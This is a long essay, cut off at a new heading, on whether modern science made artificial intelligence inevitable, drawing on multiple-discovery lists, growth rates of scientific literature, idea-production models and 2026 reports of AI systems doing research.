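# Did modern science make artificial intelligence inevitable?

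## What it would mean for AI to be bound to arrive

The inevitability claim about artificial intelligence (AI) is that once modern science existed, and as long as nobody stopped it, people would build general-purpose machine intelligence under almost any course of events. Modern science is the way of studying nature that came out of the scientific revolution in Europe, roughly from 1540 to 1700, when experiment, mathematics and open publication became standard. General-purpose machine intelligence means a machine that can do most kinds of intellectual work, unlike earlier machines built for a single task such as playing chess or sorting mail. The opposite view is that AI was contingent, meaning that it depended on events or choices that could easily have gone another way.

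The strongest current statement of the claim comes from Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*. They think that physical constraints and economic incentives have, to a first approximation, already settled where civilization is going, and that people will arrive at much the same inventions, in much the same sequence, whatever they now decide. Laid out in steps, the argument is this:

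1. Knowledge accumulates in an order that prerequisites fix. Prerequisites are the knowledge, tools and materials without which nobody can make a given invention. Nobody could build a telescope before learning to grind lenses.
2. Once the prerequisites exist, discovery follows soon, and often several people get there independently.
3. The prerequisites of AI came out of ordinary science and engineering.
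4. Competition ensures that somebody builds whatever brings a large advantage.

It follows that general-purpose AI will come, and that people can only hurry it or hold it up for a while.

Barnett and colleagues support some of these steps better than others. They have good anecdotes to show that discoveries come promptly. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. These anecdotes fit the view of the sociologist Robert Merton, who, like William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas before him, thought that discoveries are normally made more than once, by people working independently. Barnett and colleagues add that civilizations with no contact developed similar technologies.

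They offer much less on AI's own prerequisites. From the revenue of the chip maker Nvidia, they infer that enough compute (the amount of calculation needed to train or run a model) for a model like OpenAI's GPT-4 became available only around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, a short gap of two years. But this is a single case, and it shows only that one company used the chips soon after they existed. It doesn't explain why the chips existed or why anyone thought a language model was worth the expense.

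On competition, they go further than the inevitability claim requires. They conclude that machines will replace human workers in virtually every job, because a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present, while a worker with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room. A machine able to do most intellectual work might exist but replace only some workers, or none, so the inevitability claim could be true even if theirs is false.

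The three also have a financial interest in the matter, since they founded Mechanize, a company that makes simulated workplaces in which AI models learn to do jobs. Their launch announcement, *Mechanize, Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), gives the company's purpose as "the full automation of the economy" and puts the market at the roughly $60 trillion a year that the world's workers earn. Their essay on inevitability ends with an invitation to apply for a job. This interest is a reason to check their examples, but it doesn't make their argument wrong. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) points out that people who expect AI to transform society feel pressure to build it first, so believing that AI is inevitable may help to make it so.

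### What had arrived by late 2026

To some extent, artificial intelligence has already arrived. In November 2026 AI systems helped to produce a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproved for 167 years. Many smaller results appeared in the same ten days, some from a sixteen-year-old at school running AI programs on her laptop, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). People still chose the problems and supplied the opening strategies. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that come without instructions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). AI systems do less well at ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at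 real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six leading models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its own employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains part of the contrast: benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on them.

Whether this amounts to artificial general intelligence (AGI), the industry's usual name for general-purpose machine intelligence, depends on who is using the term. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, announced in September that AGI had arrived. Siegler (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" and, in the same briefing, described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, traces how the meaning of a term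 from technical papers has slipped, and the AGI Society notes that no generally accepted test exists. The writer Ethan Mollick, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, called Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", meaning very strong in some places and oddly weak in others, which seems about right. The models of late 2026 meet or nearly meet the definition at the head of this section, depending on whether being "able" to do a piece of work means passing a test of it or doing it well enough for an employer to rely on.

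Existing AI systems show that machines can do broad intellectual work, but they are no evidence that this was bound to happen, since many things happen that need not have.

### Whether, when, in what form, by whom

The claim that AI was bound to arrive may mean that it would have arrived eventually, that it would have arrived around now, that it would have looked like today's models, or that the same people would have built it. Some of these can be true even if others are false. On 14 February 1876, a lawyer for Alexander Graham Bell applied for a patent on the telephone, and a lawyer for Elisha Gray filed notice of an almost identical device the same day. There was little doubt by then that the telephone would be invented, and roughly when, even though it was still undecided that morning who would own it.

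People who call AI inevitable often answer only some of these questions. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote in 1983 that a technological "Singularity", a point past which machine intelligence would carry events beyond human understanding, was more certain than the processes that would bring it about. He thought nobody could yet predict those processes and, as Fisher and Severini report, considered them unimportant. He was therefore firm that the Singularity would happen but didn't say what form it would take. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, is nearly as firm. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he calls AI's creation "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor", and adds that if one company held back, others would build it "nearly as fast". On this view, losing any one builder would delay AI only a little. Amodei also leaves its form open, since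 his definition of powerful AI allows for a design quite different from today's language models.

Barnett and colleagues claim more. They hold that the order and manner of invention are also largely settled, which is an answer about form, and they concede only that the date can vary, because barriers "only delay" the result. They don't say how long the delay could be. Their claim would be little weakened if a ban or a missing inventor could have held AI back by two years, but if the delay could have been two hundred years, most people would say that AI had not been inevitable in any sense they cared about.

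An inevitability claim also needs a starting date. Amodei picks the transistor, then allows that one might go back to the control of fire. The later the starting date, the weaker the claim, because more is taken for granted. Someone who says that AI was inevitable from 2020, when the chips were on sale and the money was available, assumes nearly everything a historian would want explained. Saying that AI was inevitable from the scientific revolution is a much stronger claim, because it implies that the transistor, the digital computer and the theory behind both were also bound to arrive.

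### One possible future, or one destination

Two ideas tend to run together under the word "inevitable". Strict determinism is the view that the state of the world at one moment, together with the laws of nature, leaves only one possible future. If it is true, AI was inevitable, but so was the order in which the two telephone filings reached the clerk. It cannot single out AI. Robustness is a more useful idea: an outcome is robust if it comes about from many different starting points and survives most changes along the way. (Technological determinism, a family of views on which technology follows its own logic, shapes society, or both, is different again.)

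An outcome can be almost inevitable even when chance governs each step towards it. Suppose somebody rolls a die until a six comes up. Many futures are possible, yet the probability of seeing no six in *n* rolls is (5/6)ⁿ, which is about one in nine thousand after fifty rolls. A six is almost certain to come up eventually, but the number of rolls it takes varies widely. One player in six gets it on the first roll, and about one in nine is still rolling after the twelfth. Conversely, a process can obey exact laws without making a particular outcome inevitable. A ball at rest on a sharp ridge obeys such laws, but a slight draught decides which valley it ends in.

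The distant future can be easier to predict than the near future. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, gives the example of a traveller whose location may be hard to guess an hour into a journey, but who will predictably have reached her destination after five hours. Researchers who study dynamical systems call such a destination an attractor, a state or path toward which a wide range of starting conditions lead. Singh, Rushikesh and colleagues (2025), in *The Universe Learning Itself*, describe the history of the universe in these terms, from the Big Bang to machine learning, and list as an open question whether the appearance of AI is a generic attractor or "a finely tuned contingency".

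Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream running down to a valley floor, which describes an attractor. They also use the word "predetermined", which suggests strict determinism, but their evidence doesn't bear on that. Two people inventing the same thing is only a sign of robustness. The stream is just an illustration, and it can't settle whether technology has one valley floor or several, which is the point in dispute. Bostrom, who is sympathetic to the general idea, allows for points at which history could have taken either of two paths and ended with quite different technologies.

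### Why the claim is always conditional

Bostrom has also given the idea its most careful wording, which he calls the Technological Completion Conjecture. If scientific and technological efforts "do not effectively cease", then people will in time obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". Bostrom compares research to pouring sand into a large box. Where people pour determines where the sand piles up first, but if they keep pouring, the box eventually fills. On this view, people will obtain even a capability that nobody pursues directly, either by an indirect route or because general progress makes the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

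Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but so hard to reach that no amount of effort would achieve it. Or people might be able to develop something and never do so, even while research continued in related fields. AI's recent record makes the first possibility look remote for general-purpose machine intelligence. The second is still a concern in principle, because a world that kept its physics and medicine but put AI permanently off limits would be a counterexample. Barnett and colleagues deny that such a world could last, based on their premise about competition.

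Any serious version of the claim must include the condition that research continues. A die will turn up a six only if someone keeps rolling it and one of its faces is a six. Similarly, every argument from how discoveries are made assumes that people will keep making them. War, the collapse of civilization or a general loss of interest in science would end the series, and no facts about lenses or aluminium could show that these will not happen. Fisher and Severini sort believers in a coming transformation by how they treat this point. The "strong" ones, among them Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who has called the Singularity humanity's destiny, treat the mechanisms of progress as enough by themselves. The "weak" ones, such as Bostrom, say that the transformation will probably happen, provided that technological development continues and machine superintelligence is feasible. The strong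 version is more confident because it leaves these conditions unstated.

If the condition concerned only AI research, a defender could answer any imaginary history without AI by saying that research there had "effectively ceased", and no history could count against the claim. The condition therefore has to concern science as a whole. Another weakness is the word "eventually", which sets no deadline, so the conjecture would be just as true if AI had come in the year 4000. The conjecture also covers only whether people obtain capabilities, and Bostrom says they may never use the ones they obtain. He even allows that in a "re-run" of history the Industrial Revolution might never have come, with inventions arriving slowly instead. Someone could accept all of this and still think that the AI of the 2020s resulted from accidents of twentieth-century history.

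### Taking one thing away

To find out which parts of a history were robust, one can remove a single person, event or institution and ask what would have changed. The answer is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if some event had gone differently, and it is worth asking for one on each of the four questions. If Bell had died in 1875, Gray's notice would still have reached the patent office in February 1876. The telephone would have arrived in much the same form, with a different name on the patent, and perhaps somewhat later, because a notice of that kind covered an invention still in progress.

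The atomic bomb is a better model, because a historian has estimated how much later it would have come under different conditions. The Soviet Union exploded its first bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, with help from spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. Bostrom, following the historian David Holloway, estimates in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that the Soviet bomb would have taken another year or two without the spies. The same state would still have built it, only later. It is far less certain what would have happened without the Manhattan Project itself, since Soviet physicists would have lacked the proof that a bomb works and much of their reason to hurry.

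Bostrom considers a larger removal in a thought experiment. The physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in September 1933. Bostrom imagines a world in which a bomb needs only glass, metal and a battery, Szilard keeps quiet, and the American government closes every university physics department to protect the secret. He expects the secret to get out anyway, because students shut out of their field would guess at the reason and scientists abroad would find the answer themselves. This is a forecast about an invented world, so it is not evidence in the way that Holloway's estimate is, but it does show that the test can be applied to anything from one physicist to a whole country's physics.

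The size of the removal matters because small removals nearly always make an invention look inevitable. Removing Bell still leaves Gray with the telegraph companies, the patent office and decades of published work on electricity, which are why he was close behind. Removing inventors one by one shows that they could replace one another. To learn whether AI would have arrived without the things they shared, one has to remove those things too, and the largest of them is the habit of publishing results so that strangers can build on them.

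## How science builds on its own results

Strangers build on a published result in fairly regular stages. They check it, libraries store it, and later researchers combine it with other results. Sometimes the combination is an instrument that produces results nobody could have obtained before. The early study of air pressure went through every stage.

In Florence in 1643, Evangelista Torricelli and Vincenzo Viviani filled a glass tube with mercury and upended it in a basin. The mercury sank to a height of about 76 centimetres, and Torricelli concluded that the weight of the air outside was holding it up. He described the experiment in letters, and news of it reached France, where Blaise Pascal reasoned that if air has weight, the column should be shorter on a mountain, where there is less air above it. In 1648 his brother-in-law carried a tube up the Puy de Dôme and found the column shorter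 by about eight centimetres. In England, Robert Boyle and Robert Hooke then combined the tube with an air pump. Boyle knew of the pump's German prototype only from a book. As they pumped the air out of a glass vessel, the mercury inside it fell. Boyle published the results in 1660. Scientists also used the pump to investigate questions Torricelli had never asked, such as whether sound can travel without air.

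Scientists have a selfish reason to share their results. *Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz, 2020) describes a scientist's main reward as recognition from colleagues, who can give it only for work they have seen. When governments stop scientists from sharing results, science builds on itself more slowly. During the Second World War much research went on in secret, perhaps more vigorously than before, but British scientific literature grew by only 2.6% a year between 1940 and 1948, compared with nearly 7% in the decade that followed.

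### Knowing that it works and knowing why

In *The Gifts of Athena* (2002), the economic historian Joel Mokyr divides useful knowledge into prescriptive knowledge, which consists of techniques, or instructions for getting something done, and propositional knowledge, which consists of beliefs about how nature behaves. A brewer can have a reliable recipe without knowing that yeast is alive. Mokyr calls the propositional knowledge behind a technique its epistemic base, and argues that a wider base lets people improve the technique further. Inventors with a narrow base can only try variations and soon run out of good ones, while a wide base lets them work out beforehand which variations are worth trying and which are impossible.

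Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712, which pumped water out of coal mines, required little scientific knowledge. Steam filled a cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed it, and the atmosphere pushed a piston down into the partial vacuum. The engine relied on air pressure, though it is unclear how much Newcomen, an ironmonger, had read about it. He could build it without knowing what heat was. The early engines turned 1% or less of the coal's energy into work. In 1765 James Watt realized that much of the steam went to reheating the cylinder after the water jet had cooled it. He moved the condensing to a separate vessel, which cut the fuel bill by well over half.

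In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot asked how efficient a steam engine could be. His answer, in modern form, is that an engine running between a hot source at temperature T₁ and a cold one at T₂ can turn at most 1 − T₂/T₁ of the heat into work, with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. For steam at 100°C (373 kelvin) and surroundings at 20°C (293 kelvin), the limit is 21%. For steam at 200°C it is 38%. The limit is the same whatever fluid the engine uses, so an engineer who knows this can stop looking for a better fluid than steam and look for ways to run the engine hotter.

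Carnot's book sold badly and he died in 1832. In 1845 William Thomson, the future Lord Kelvin, searched the Paris bookshops for it but couldn't find a copy, so he had to learn the argument from another engineer's paper. Within about six years he and Rudolf Clausius had made it part of thermodynamics, the general theory of heat and work. Carl von Linde used the theory to design refrigerators. He also taught it to Rudolf Diesel, who started from Carnot's limit and designed an engine that compresses air until it is hot enough to ignite the fuel. Diesel's engine of 1897 turned about a quarter of the fuel's energy into work.

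Here the technique came first, a puzzle about the technique led to the theory, and the theory then led to machines that nobody had reached by trial and error. This supports the claim of inevitability, because once the reasons are in print, the next step no longer depends on one gifted tinkerer. Many of the students at Linde's lectures could have taken it. But air pressure was worth an ironmonger's time because coal mines were flooding, and no theory of gases could have created that practical need.

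### How fast the record has grown

Derek de Solla Price, a historian who pioneered the measurement of scientific growth, thought that science grows like money at compound interest: "the bigger a thing is, the faster it grows". Bornmann and colleagues, who quote him, tested this by pooling four databases of scientific literature, the longest going back to 1665, and fitting curves to the running total of publications. Up to 2018, the total grew by an average of 4.10% a year, doubling every 17.3 years. Anything growing at that rate from 1670 to 2018 would double twenty times and end up about a million times larger. Price also expected growth to level off as society ran short of people and money for research, but a curve that levels off fitted the literature as a whole worse than a plain exponential.

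The pace varied a good deal from one period to the next:

| Period | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1675–1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 years |
| 1815–1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 years |
| 1881–1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 years |
| since 1952 | 5.08% | 14.0 years |

An earlier study, *Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann and Mutz, 2014), counted the older works that modern papers cite. It found three phases of growth since the mid-1600s, with the growth rate tripling from each phase to the next. The later figures conflict with this pattern, showing that the literature grew faster in the mid-nineteenth century than it has since 1952. They are probably the better guide, because counting citations misses papers that nobody cites any more.

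A count of papers is also a poor measure of knowledge. A scientist who spreads one finding over three papers triples the count without adding any knowledge. Bornmann and colleagues cite research on more than 40,000 scientists that found individuals publish no more than scientists did a century ago, after allowing for co-authors. The literature grew mainly because there were more scientists.

### Invention as recombination

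In "Recombinant Growth" (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman gave a reason why a large stock of ideas should produce new ones faster than a small stock. He treated new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as a plant breeder crosses existing varieties. A stock of *n* ideas contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten ideas make 45 pairs and a thousand make 499,500. Each successful combination joins the stock and can be paired with the others, and before long there are more pairs than any population could examine. Weitzman concluded that people will not run out of possible ideas, and that growth is limited by the labour and money needed to turn promising ones into something usable.

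In *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (2014), Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues looked for this process in American patents from 1790 to 2010. Patent examiners label each invention with one or more of about 161,000 codes for technological capabilities. One code covers the use of certain superconductors in measuring and testing. Overall, 77% of the patents have at least two codes. Nearly half of nineteenth-century patents had only one, compared with about 12% of recent ones. About 60% of patents have a combination of codes that no earlier patent had, and this share has hardly changed in two centuries. The other 40% reuse a known combination, often to refine it. New codes, by contrast, appeared about as fast as new patents until 1870 and much more slowly afterwards.

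The slowdown in new codes may be partly a result of how the patent office assigns them. Whenever the office adds a code, it also applies it to any older patents that fit, so a patent from 1880 can carry a code that an examiner wrote in 1980. This makes it hard to trust the count of about 150,000 codes in use by the late nineteenth century, which would mean that inventors had nearly all their building blocks before anyone made a transistor.

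A firmer result is that inventors have tried only a minute fraction of the possible combinations, and return to some of them far more often than a random search would. Youn and colleagues suggest that this is because many combinations would be useless (they mention an espresso-making toothbrush), and because the skills, markets and professions of the day lead inventors to favour certain combinations. A growing stock of parts therefore makes it very likely that people will keep inventing, but doesn't determine what they will invent. A defender of the inevitability claim can reply that general-purpose machine intelligence has so many uses that inventors working on different problems would arrive at it. That may well be right, but the argument depends on the usefulness of AI, not on accumulation alone.

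### An equation for the growth of knowledge

Economists often describe the growth of knowledge with a single equation:

dA/dt = θ · S^λ · A^φ

A is the stock of ideas, which economists usually infer from productivity, and dA/dt is the amount that people add to it per year. S is the number of researchers, and θ (theta) is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda) describes the effect of having more researchers at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers have twice as many new ideas. If it is less than 1, they have less than twice as many, because some duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ (phi) describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. When φ is positive, earlier discoveries make later ones easier, as the air pump did for Boyle. When φ is negative, people have already made the easy discoveries and the remaining ones take more work.

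The long-run growth rate follows in a few lines. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of knowledge, g = θ · S^λ · A^(φ−1). Suppose that the number of researchers grows at a steady rate *n*. Then S^λ grows at the rate λn, and A^(φ−1) grows at the rate (φ − 1)g, which is negative if φ is below 1. For g to stay constant these two have to cancel, so λn + (φ − 1)g = 0, and therefore

g = λn / (1 − φ)

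If the number of researchers grows by 2% a year and λ is 1, then φ = 0.5 gives growth of 4% a year, and φ = −2 gives 0.67%.

If the number of researchers stops growing, knowledge still accumulates in both cases, but A rises by a smaller percentage each year. With φ = 0.5, the next doubling of A takes about 21 years instead of 17, but with φ = −2 it takes 350 years instead of 104. Bostrom's conjecture about technological completion requires only that research does not effectively cease, and research continues in both cases. The claim that AI was bound to come within a few centuries of the scientific revolution may also require the number of researchers to keep growing.

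The equation also describes how fast A grows, but not which inventions make it grow. A is a single number, and a better plough, a vaccine and a faster chip all add to it. Two civilizations could therefore have the same A, number of researchers and exponents even if only one of them had computers.

### More researchers for the same growth

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measures how much research it takes to produce growth. It divides research spending by the wages of highly educated workers to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. It then divides the growth rate by that number to get research productivity.

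Their best-known case is the computer chip. From 1971, the number of transistors on a chip grew at a steady 35% a year, doubling about every two years, a pace that companies treated as a target. By 2014, keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers as in 1971, so research productivity had fallen by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year. The factor depends on whose research is counted. The most conservative count gives 8, and a broad one gives 26.

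Research productivity has also fallen in most other fields. In research on crop yields, it fell by around 5% a year. In the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity has fallen 41-fold, so the country has to double its research about every 13 years to grow as fast as before. On one of two measures, though, cotton research became more productive, and so did cancer research until the mid-1980s, when its productivity began to fall.

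*The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) uses the equation to convert these findings into values of φ. For the economy as a whole, taking λ as 1, φ is about −2, while for chips it is about 0.8. Earlier designs did help chip designers, but not enough to sustain growth of 35% a year without many more designers.

Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises productivity by a fixed percentage, so a farmer who goes from 100 bushels to 110 has had as much of an idea as one who goes from 10 to 11. They admit that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, measure ideas by patents. Using 45 years of data on American firms, they find that patents per unit of research spending have gone up, but that firms grow less for a given amount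 of patenting. Patents are also an imperfect measure, because a change in the law can alter what counts as one. The two groups disagree about why growth has needed more and more research, but on either view people kept having ideas.

The exponents are rough estimates. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, report that often no measure of research effort predicts progress much better than an equation that leaves out the researchers. (Erdil and Besiroglu later wrote the essay on inevitability with Barnett.) Recombination is one reason, because the decisive idea may come from another field. Bloom and colleagues had to drop the price of lighting as a case because generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs came out of too many kinds of research to count. The chess program Stockfish abruptly became more efficient in 2020, when its developers added neural networks, and nobody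 could have predicted that from the number of people working on chess programs. These are good reasons to distrust a value such as 0.8, but they do less to weaken the broader finding about chips, where even the lowest estimate is an eightfold increase in effort.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil draws a much more confident conclusion from the history of computing. As Fisher and Severini explain, he accepts that any single technology follows an S-shaped curve, growing quickly before it levels off. But he argues that each technology builds on the ones before it, so a new, steeper curve starts as the last one flattens. Together these curves form an exponential, which Kurzweil calls the law of accelerating returns. He extends it back through brains and living cells to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang, and forward to a merger of human and machine intelligence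 in the mid-2040s.

With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate of knowledge rises only if φ in the equation is above 1. A then becomes infinite at a finite date, which is the mathematical meaning of a singularity. When φ is exactly 1, the same number of researchers produces steady exponential growth. The estimates for chips, Kurzweil's model case, and for the American economy are both below 1. Chips improved exponentially because companies paid for 18 times as much research.

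Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell 41-fold for the economy as a whole. They anticipated an objection Kurzweil could raise, that research on any one technology always gets harder but new technologies make up for it. If that were so, productivity across the economy should have held steady. The scientific literature hasn't accelerated as Kurzweil's law would suggest either.

The American historian Henry Adams had tried something similar a century earlier. He noticed that coal output kept doubling, derived a "Law of Acceleration" for technology and then for thought, and calculated that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. AI advanced very quickly in 2025, but progress did not become infinite.

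A better version of Kurzweil's argument is that knowledge increases the number of researchers. A country that grows richer can educate more people and pay more of them to do research, so growth can speed up for a while even if φ is well below 1. Something like this has happened in the United States, where Jones calculates that population growth accounts for only about a fifth of economic growth since 1950, and that more than four-fifths came from better education, a better use of people's talents and a larger share of people in research. None of these can increase forever, because schooling is limited by the length of a life and the share of people in research cannot exceed 100%. Jones expects growth to slow unless something else sustains it, such as research by machines or by talented people in China and India who never had the chance to do it before.

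### AI as a supply of researchers

If AI systems did all the research, and their number and ability grew in proportion to A, then S = kA for some constant *k*, and the equation would become dA/dt = θk^λ · A^(λ+φ). Growth would then accelerate whenever λ + φ is greater than 1. With λ = 1, it would accelerate if φ is 0.8, as for chips, but not if φ is −2, as for the economy as a whole. It is uncertain whether AI research is more like chips or the whole economy, and estimates of φ in a young field depend especially heavily on who is counted as a researcher.

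Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026, and that the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of that year as in 2024. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), citing the company's share prospectus, reports that Claude's share was over 90% by September and that the average amount of code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. The jump from eight to 45 may partly reflect the switch from the typical engineer to the average, which a few people running large numbers of AI agents can raise without changing what the typical engineer does.

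Anthropic concedes that the amount of code also overstates the gain. In March 2026 it asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with its best model compared with what they would produce without AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

In August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from about 1% earlier in the year, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). It worked alongside people on more than 90% of the work, and none of the work the company measured was fully autonomous. In one experiment, Anthropic had a team of Claude agents study whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents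 closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. They devised every experiment themselves, although people had chosen the problem and the scoring. Their method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

Anthropic argues that choosing the problem matters less than one might think, because most progress in AI comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This is closer to Newcomen's way of working than to Carnot's, and Claude is already good at it. On Mokyr's account, such tinkering would eventually run out unless somebody found out why the methods work. Anthropic names other possible limits, including the supply of chips and electricity and how fast people can review what Claude writes. Even so, it told investors in November that it might be about to reach its own threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress. Europa Press notes that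 this was a judgment about future models, and that the company's measurements lag behind events, so an acceleration could be under way before anyone there had confirmed it.

This loop affects how fast AI improves from now on, but it started too late to explain why AI exists. The amount of code per engineer at Anthropic stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, while people were building the first Claude models, and began to climb only in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it. Human researchers developed the chips, the neural networks and the first large language models, and their numbers had been growing for three centuries for reasons unrelated to AI.

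## What the lists of simultaneous discoveries show

As the number of researchers grew, more of them worked on the same problems, and some independently found the same answers. Robert Merton called such discoveries *multiples*. A *singleton* is a discovery that only one person or team is known to have made. If most discoveries are multiples, few discoverers were indispensable, as the second step of the argument for inevitability requires. For more than a century, scholars have defended that step mainly by compiling lists of multiples.

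### From Kroeber to Merton

One of the first well-known lists was part of an argument about race. In *The Superorganic*, the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber (1917) opposed writers who explained the achievements of nations by heredity. He accepted that inborn talent varies and that inventors have more of it than most people. But he argued that every large population has its share of talented people, and that what they invent depends on the civilization around them. He thought a hundred Aristotles among cave dwellers would have done less for science than a dozen mediocre researchers in the twentieth century.

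As evidence, Kroeber listed about a dozen achievements with rival claimants, including the telephone, the steamboat, photography and anaesthesia. He didn't say how he chose them. Reaching the South Pole doesn't belong on the list, since Roald Amundsen and Robert Scott got there within five weeks of each other because they were racing.

Kroeber spent longer on natural selection. Charles Darwin had left his theory unpublished for twenty years when Alfred Russel Wallace sent him the same idea in 1858. Kroeber was sure that if both men had died, others who were close to the idea would soon have published it. He named none of them, though he could have mentioned Patrick Matthew, who had set out the idea in 1831 in the appendix to a book on growing timber for warships.

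His other main example was Gregor Mendel, who presented his laws of heredity in 1865. Biologists ignored them until 1900, when three botanists reported the same laws within weeks of each other. Kroeber concluded that Mendelian heredity "could have been discovered only then", although Mendel had discovered it 35 years earlier. The example actually shows that a discovery can come too early for anyone to use it, and that other people may then make it again. This is good evidence that biologists would have discovered the laws eventually, but not that they would have done so on any particular date.

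Ogburn and Thomas (1922) were more systematic. For *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they went through histories of the sciences and of mechanical invention and listed 148 cases. They put question marks beside doubtful claims and left out the circulation of the blood because Andrea Cesalpino's contribution was too unlike William Harvey's. They were less strict elsewhere, crediting the principle of hydrostatics to both Archimedes and Simon Stevin, who lived some 1,800 years later and had read Archimedes.

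Many of the 148 are facts of nature. Four people observed sunspots in 1611, soon after the telescope came into use, and it is no surprise that they all saw the same spots. Only thirteen cases are in the group for mechanical inventions, such as the sewing machine and the typewriter, where inventors have more freedom to produce different things. Ogburn and Thomas thought the argument held for inventions too. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, quotes their question: "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" (Kelly also says that they searched scientists' letters and notebooks, but by their own account they relied on published histories.)

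Four decades later, Merton and his collaborator Elinor Barber studied 264 multiples, which Merton (1961) reported on in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*. Of these, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, 17 had four, 6 had five, 8 had six, one had seven and two had nine. Some later writers give the total as 261, which leaves out the last three cases. About two-thirds of the multiples therefore had only two known discoverers. In those cases, the discovery would still have been made if either discoverer had died young, but the count can't show what would have happened without both.

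Merton added that many people had arrived at the theory of multiples independently, which made it a multiple too. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) lists some twenty people and groups who had stated it in the previous century or so, among them Friedrich Engels, Albert Einstein and the editorial writers of the London *Times*. This shows that the idea comes easily to people but doesn't show that it is true, since, as Merton himself noted, scientists sometimes make the same mistake independently.

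### Why singletons became the puzzle

Merton argued that discoveries normally have more than one author, reversing the common assumption that duplicates are coincidences. In a passage that *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes, he called singletons, or discoveries with one author, "the residual cases, requiring special explanation", and proposed that all discoveries are multiples in principle, including those that look like singletons. His reason was that announcing a discovery stops others who are close to making it. Kelly gives the example of the mathematician Jacques Hadamard, who wrote that he would drop a set of questions when he saw other authors following the same line. Lists of simultaneous discoveries therefore omit the results that Hadamard would have reached.

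This makes the thesis hard to test. A multiple confirms it, and a defender can explain any singleton as a multiple that an announcement cut short. A discovery that nobody announced would help. The English chemist and physicist Henry Cavendish provided several, because he published only part of his work. In the early 1770s he showed that the force between electric charges falls with the square of the distance, and Charles-Augustin de Coulomb published the same law in 1785. In 1781 Cavendish found the relation between voltage and current that Georg Ohm published in 1827. Others made both discoveries again, as Merton would expect, but the first took about twelve years and the second took 46.

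Merton also limited his claim in a way that people who cite his lists tend to leave out. He wrote that discoveries become virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. Nobody knows how many investigators are enough, because historians know who succeeded but seldom know how many others tried and failed. Merton therefore said that the inevitability holds only under conditions that remain "poorly identified".

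A calculation shows how much the missing number matters. Suppose that each team working on a problem has a 20% chance of solving it within ten years, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, with ten teams, but only 36% with two. A government agency that regards duplicate research as waste and funds only one team may save money on an easy problem. On a hard one, Merton warned, it could make the discovery "anything but inevitable", at least for a time. Duplicates also help a discovery get noticed. Biologists overlooked Mendel's findings when he published them alone, but the findings were much harder to miss when three botanists reported them in one spring.

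### How many scientists a genius is worth

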